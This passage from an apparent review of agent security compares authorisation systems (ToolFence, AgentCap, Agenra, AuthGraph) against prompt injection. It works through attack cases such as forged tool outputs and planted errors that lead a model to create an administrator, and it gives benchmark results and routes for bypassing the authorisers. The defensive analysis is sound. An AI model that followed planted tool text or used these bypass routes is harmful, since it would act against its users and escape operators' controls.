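In the passkey attack, the user asked which doors Emma could open, and a hostile tool returned John's passkey. A structured format wouldn't help, because John's passkey is a valid value in the correct field.

It's also unclear how a semantic gate could have detected the problem. The program looked up Emma's passkey and used whatever came back, and the query that Felendler and colleagues print returns only door codes, so nothing in the answer identifies John. They report that their design blocked every attack, but don't explain how it blocked this one. The gate may have had other information, or it may have rejected the answer for a reason that would also apply to an honest one. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for summaries applies here too. If honest and forged results look the same, a judge can't allow most of the honest ones and refuse most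 of the forged ones.

CAGE helps only if the false value is close to the true one. Suppose a policy lets a passkey stay active after up to five failed attempts at a door, and the developer allows for an error of one. If a tool reports five attempts when there were six, CAGE will require a review before the passkey can stay active. If the tool reports none when there were twelve, CAGE will let the passkey stay active without a review.

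A falsified role is harder to handle, because changing a single category can turn a viewer into an administrator. If the developer counts this as a plausible error, CAGE will defeat the forgery by refusing any action that a viewer couldn't take. But real administrators will then need a person's approval for all administrative work. To tell a real administrator from a forged one, the software has to look up the role in a record that the attacker can't change.

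## Authorising each action outside the model

Before each action runs, an authoriser checks it against its own record of what the agent may do, which the attacker can't reach. Even if a planted error completely misleads the model, the attack fails if the authoriser refuses the action.

ToolFence, AgentCap, Agenra and AuthGraph, all from 2026, work this way. In the attack on the door database, a user asks who has access to door C, a planted exception misleads the model, and the model proposes a call that creates an administrator. The designers didn't test this attack, but judging by their published rules and prompts, all four systems would probably refuse the call. In two of them, the refusal could depend on another language model.

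### ToolFence and the unforeseen step

Like Progent, ToolFence derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also let it add permissions during the task, because a plan made in advance often leaves out a step that the agent turns out to need. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the developer has checked. It writes a set of permissions, each naming a tool, the acceptable sources for its important arguments, and the number of times the agent may use it.
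2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software looks for a permission that covers it.
3. If no permission exists for that kind of call, the software blocks it and asks another model, the judge, whether the user's request justifies a new one.
4. If the judge agrees, the software adds the permission. The agent must then propose the call again and pass the check in step 2.

In step 2, the software allows call c under permission γ only if

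StageOK(s, γ) ∧ ToolEffectOK(c, γ) ∧ BindOK(args(c), γ, D) ∧ κ > 0

Here, s is the stage the task has reached, D is everything the tools have returned so far, and κ is the number of uses left. BindOK checks the arguments. A permission can require the exact value in the user's request, or a value from a particular field of a particular tool's output. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number has to come from that file. Text in D can supply such a value, but it can't create a permission.

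The question about door C would produce permissions to read the schema and run a query. The call to add an administrator matches neither, so it goes to the judge. In Li and colleagues' published prompt, the judge is given the user's request, the tool's description and the kinds of source the arguments would come from, but not the arguments' values, so the attacker has little opportunity to persuade it. The prompt also instructs the judge to refuse anything that serves a goal the user didn't request, or when it is unsure. The judge would very probably refuse this call, but the decision still depends on a model's judgement.

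The developer has to trust both models, the checked list of tools, and the software that records where values came from. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for both models.

### AgentCap's permission for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, require a new permission for every call. A person writes the policy in advance for the whole application. When the agent proposes a call, it also states a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. The policy engine, which is ordinary software, then checks that:

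- it hasn't suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour
- the policy includes this kind of call
- the protected arguments have an acceptable source
- the policy allows the stated purpose
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent already holds any permissions that this one depends on
- the new permission wouldn't form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds

If the call passes every check, the engine issues a signed token for that action. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call to the tool.

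If nobody needs the door agent to create accounts, the policy can leave that action out, and the engine will refuse the call without using a model. If staff also use the agent to add colleagues, the policy has to include account creation. The purpose stated for the call then offers little protection, because the deceived model chooses that purpose and can give it as managing users.

The check on sources could still stop the attack. The new account's name appears in the planted exception, not in the user's question, so the engine would reject it if the developer had marked the name as protected and the exception as untrusted. A developer labelling the fields of a tool's normal output could easily forget to label its errors.

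Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found gaps of this kind in their own tests. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker changed, or because the false value came from an unlabelled field. AgentCap enforces its policy reliably only if the engine, gateway and signing keys are secure, and it can't correct a policy that trusts the wrong source.

### Agenra and its verified core

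Agenra is a language for writing such policies. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote its decision-making part in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs.

Before the task begins, the application installs a contract with two lists of permissions, one for the user and one for the application. Each permission names an action, what it may affect, and how many times the agent may perform it. When the agent proposes a call, the core checks that both lists allow it. It also checks the sensitivity of the data, the origin of the arguments and the number of uses left. If the call passes, the core deducts a use before the tool runs.

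A contract for the question about door C would allow schema reads and queries. Neither list would include adding users, so the core would refuse the call without using a model. But the application has to turn each request into a contract, because Agenra doesn't work out what the user wants. The core will enforce a mistaken contract as strictly as a correct one.

The proofs cover the core's decisions, but not the Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools, or the developer's description of what each tool does. They also can't show that a policy is missing a rule. The original policy for one test application let an agent send public text to an approved recipient, but didn't require the text to come from the approved version of a report. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had made in their trials, this policy accepted five that it should have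 refused. They then added the missing rule.

Most of their paper concerns the risks of changing a policy. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, with the permissions listed in that order, and the developer widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the core uses up the first permission that matches, which leaves none for B, so a legitimate task fails. The agent could also now delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

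Agenra can check whether a policy change will break existing tasks. In a test with 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved those tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certificate doesn't mean the new policy is safe. For example, raising the number of times a report can be sent from one to two keeps every existing task working but allows a second message.

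### AuthGraph's comparison with a plan

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the agent's actions with a plan made before the agent reads any outside text. A planning model, given only the user's request and the tool catalogue, lists the expected calls and the acceptable source of each important argument. A second model records the agent's actions as a graph. Because this model reads the attacker's text, it may record the wrong reasons for the agent's actions, so the checker relies on the calls and the tools' original output instead.

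If the agent has completed the plan and calls a tool the plan doesn't authorise, ordinary software blocks the call. If the plan is still in progress, a model decides whether an unexpected call is a reasonable extra step or suspicious. For tools the plan authorises, the checker examines the source of each argument. The plan can also let the planner add steps after seeing a tool's result, but only with tools named in advance.

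The plan for the door question would be to read the schema and run a query. The deceived agent tries to create the administrator before it runs the query. Because the plan is still unfinished, the automatic block doesn't apply, and a model has to decide whether to allow the action.

AuthGraph stopped a similar attack in which the user wanted a smart watch and a planted product review told the agent to change the shopping account's password. Wang and colleagues describe the detection of unrelated tools as deterministic, but the decision in that example seems to have come from a model too. Their prompt allows the verdict "suspicious" only for tools that write to outside destinations, fetch web addresses or belong to an unrelated family. Adding a user to the same door database doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The model would probably still refuse, since answering the question requires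 no changes.

Wang and colleagues trust the planner and the checker, and they assume that the attacker can't alter the tools' definitions. In the door experiment, however, the attacker could change a tool's description. ToolFence avoids this problem by basing its permissions on descriptions the developer has already checked.

### Results with and without the authorisers

The table gives each result without the authoriser and then with it. Task completion is for runs without an attack.

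| Authoriser | Test | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence | ASB, with planted text and poisoned memory | Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox, with hostile tool descriptions | Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB, with attacks spread over many steps | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
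| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points lower |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, with planted instructions | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 11.7 points lower |
| Agenra | Sending a report | Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| Agenra | Sending a report | Hermes | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
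| AuthGraph | AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | GPT-4o mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% |

These results can't show which authoriser is best, even when the studies used the same benchmark. The AgentCap study used 949 attacks from AgentDojo, while the AuthGraph study used 629. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks in one of these studies and 76% in the other.

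Li and colleagues report 108 percentages for Qwen3-max on ASB, MCPTox and AgentLAB, and 107 of them end in a digit from 1 to 4. If the final digits were evenly spread, about 43 would do so. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so the figures need independent confirmation. The published code should make that easier.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They wrote their AgentDojo policies after reading the benchmark's tasks, though they didn't change the policies in response to the results. A company can't read its users' future requests before writing its policies, so those policies might block more legitimate work than the ones tested.

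Agenra's trials were very small and used an older version of its policy. A simpler, hand-written guard also stopped all the fixed attacks, so the trials don't show that the verified core gives better protection. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20 with or without a guard, so stopping the attacks didn't help them complete more tasks.

Only the Agenra study included attacks that adapted to earlier failures. It ran five attempts per model and setting, each allowing three tries. One attempt succeeded against Hermes without a guard and none succeeded with Agenra, but there were too few attempts to conclude much. The AgentLAB attacks had been refined repeatedly against a different model, and Li and colleagues replayed the finished text without adapting it to ToolFence. The studies of AgentCap and AuthGraph report no adaptive attacks.

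An adaptive attacker would probably gain most where a model decides whether to allow an action. If a fixed rule forbids creating administrators, rewording the planted error won't change the outcome, so the attacker has to find another action that the rules allow.

### Calls that bypass the authoriser

An authoriser can refuse only calls that pass through it. With CE-MCP, it therefore has to check each call leaving the sandbox, not just the program the model submits. Cloudflare's approval system does this. The sandbox also has to block other routes to the same service, such as a direct database connection using a password left in a settings file.

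The AgentDojo agents used to test ToolFence, AgentCap and AuthGraph call tools directly, so those tests don't show how well the authorisers would work with agents that write programs. Tracking where values came from is likely to be difficult. A program might cut an account number out of a longer line or join two fields. The result might not appear in any tool's output, and ToolFence could then refuse a legitimate call because it couldn't find the value's source.

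Agenra handles this by giving the agent references to stored values and recording how each operation combines them. The developer has to declare every operation. But the agent and Agenra's records share a single Python process, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. A developer would therefore need to run model-written programs in a separate process. Otherwise, a program might be able to change the records meant to restrict it.

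The authoriser also needs a complete description of what each tool does. In one of the Agenra tests, the researchers registered a tool that deleted several items but declared only some of the deletions. The core checked the declared deletions and allowed the call, and the tool then carried out the undeclared ones too. Finally, the authoriser and the tool must interpret each call in the same way. Otherwise, the authoriser can approve one action while the tool performs another, as *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows.

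### Misuse of permitted tools

A call that creates an administrator is relatively easy to refuse, because the user's task doesn't need that tool. Li and colleagues found that the same is true of most attacks in AgentDojo. Of its 629 combinations of task and attack, 524 required a tool the user's task didn't need, 85 used the same tools with different arguments, and 20 fitted neither description. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore mostly shows that an authoriser can keep the agent from using unnecessary tools.

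The door attacker might not need the tool for adding users. If the query tool accepts any database command, the model could use it to write a new administrator into the table of accounts. An authoriser that classed this tool as read-only would let the command through. The developer could prevent this by connecting the query tool to the database through a read-only account.

Checking arguments makes permitted tools harder to misuse. When Li and colleagues removed these checks from ToolFence, the attack success rate on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. But the checks establish where a value came from, and the right source can still supply a false value. If the policy trusted the lookup tool in the passkey attack, none of the four designs would have a clear way to detect the false value.

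AuthGraph would also accept a false account number that a tool's output presents as an ordinary fact. When its model checks an argument against that output, the prompt allows it to object only if it can quote a planted instruction that demands the value.

Wang and colleagues exclude some attacks through trusted sources on principle. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository using her details in a file, but an attacker has planted an instruction there to invite a different address. They argue that the agent stayed within its authority because the user chose to trust the file. This fairly describes what AuthGraph can enforce, but the user authorised only an invitation to Alice. Wang and colleagues left two such failures out of their AgentDyn results.

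Attacks spread over several steps are also difficult to stop. In AgentLAB, the attacker plants text in emails, calendar entries and files so that a harmful action gradually seems necessary to the task. Li and colleagues report that ToolFence's judge can then approve a permission that is too broad. The attack success rate with ToolFence remained between 20% and 38%, depending on the model.

### When the check itself fails

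An authoriser is a program, so it can crash, for example if it loses its connection to the policy database or receives an argument in a form its programmer didn't expect. To fail closed, the software around the agent must refuse the call unless the authoriser has explicitly allowed it.

Developers can easily build an authoriser that fails to block tool calls. Many agent frameworks let them supply one as a function that runs before each call and raises an exception to refuse it. Frameworks also often catch exceptions so that a minor fault doesn't stop the agent. If the framework only logs the authoriser's exception, the tool still runs after a refusal or a crash. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn specifically against this because it invalidates their guarantees. A developer can test for it by deliberately making the authoriser crash and confirming that the tool doesn't run.

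A missing rule can also leave a gap without causing an error. AuthGraph's planner is supposed to name a source for every important argument of a tool that makes changes. If it omits one, the checker skips that argument. A stricter version would refuse the call, but it would also block legitimate work whenever the planner made a mistake.

Failing closed makes agents less reliable. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with ToolFence. When Li and colleagues removed the ability to add permissions during a task, so that ToolFence refused every unforeseen step, the completion rate fell to 35.8%, lower than the 40.1% with no defence. Attack success fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

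Retries create another problem. By default, each Agenra permission allows one use, and Agenra doesn't return it when a tool fails, because a payment may have gone through even if its confirmation was lost. In the door example, the schema tool's exception would use up the only permission to read the schema, so Agenra would refuse if the model's next program tried to read it again. The developer could reasonably allow several reads while keeping a limit of one on payments and new accounts. ToolFence returns the permission if it can confirm that the action didn't happen, and otherwise holds it until the outcome is known. CapLease, which records each approved use, can safely retry when the service recognises repeated requests.

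An attacker can also use refusals to disable an agent. AgentCap starts an agent's trust score at 0.8 and multiplies it by 0.7 after each refusal. The agent loses permission to make changes after two refusals, and AgentCap suspends it after three. An attacker who can plant errors might be unable to create an administrator but could still provoke enough refused calls to get the agent suspended.

The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, and a single refusal lowers the score to 0.56. After each normal result, AgentCap closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could make another payment. A lower threshold for payments would reduce this disruption but give a deceived agent more chances.

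### Rules in the prompt

Developers can try to get similar protection by changing the prompt instead of adding an authoriser. Li et al. and Wang et al. each tested two common methods. One repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task. The other, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test and model | No defence | Repeated request | Spotlighting | Authoriser |
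|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 9.6% | 11.2% | 0% (ToolFence) |
| AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 29.4% (ToolFence) |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% | 25% | 23% | 1% (AuthGraph) |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 31% | 28% | 2% (AuthGraph) |

The authorisers stopped many more attacks than the prompts did in every test, and the prompts made little difference on AgentLAB. But repeating the request also helped with ordinary work. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks with the repeated request, 79% without it and 76% with AuthGraph. Under attack, it completed 69% with the repeated request and 58% with AuthGraph. A developer could use both, since a better prompt reduces how many bad calls the authoriser has to catch.

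The comparison is a little unfair to prompts, because neither method forbids a particular action. Shah's instruction not to carry out repairs was more specific, and it worked well on every model except Llama 3.3 70B. A fairer test would put the same rule, such as a ban on adding users, in both the prompt and an authoriser, and run the same attacks against each. In Shah's tests, an authoriser enforcing the ban on repairs would also have refused the commands that Llama still ran, provided every call passed through it and it correctly identified which ones made changes.
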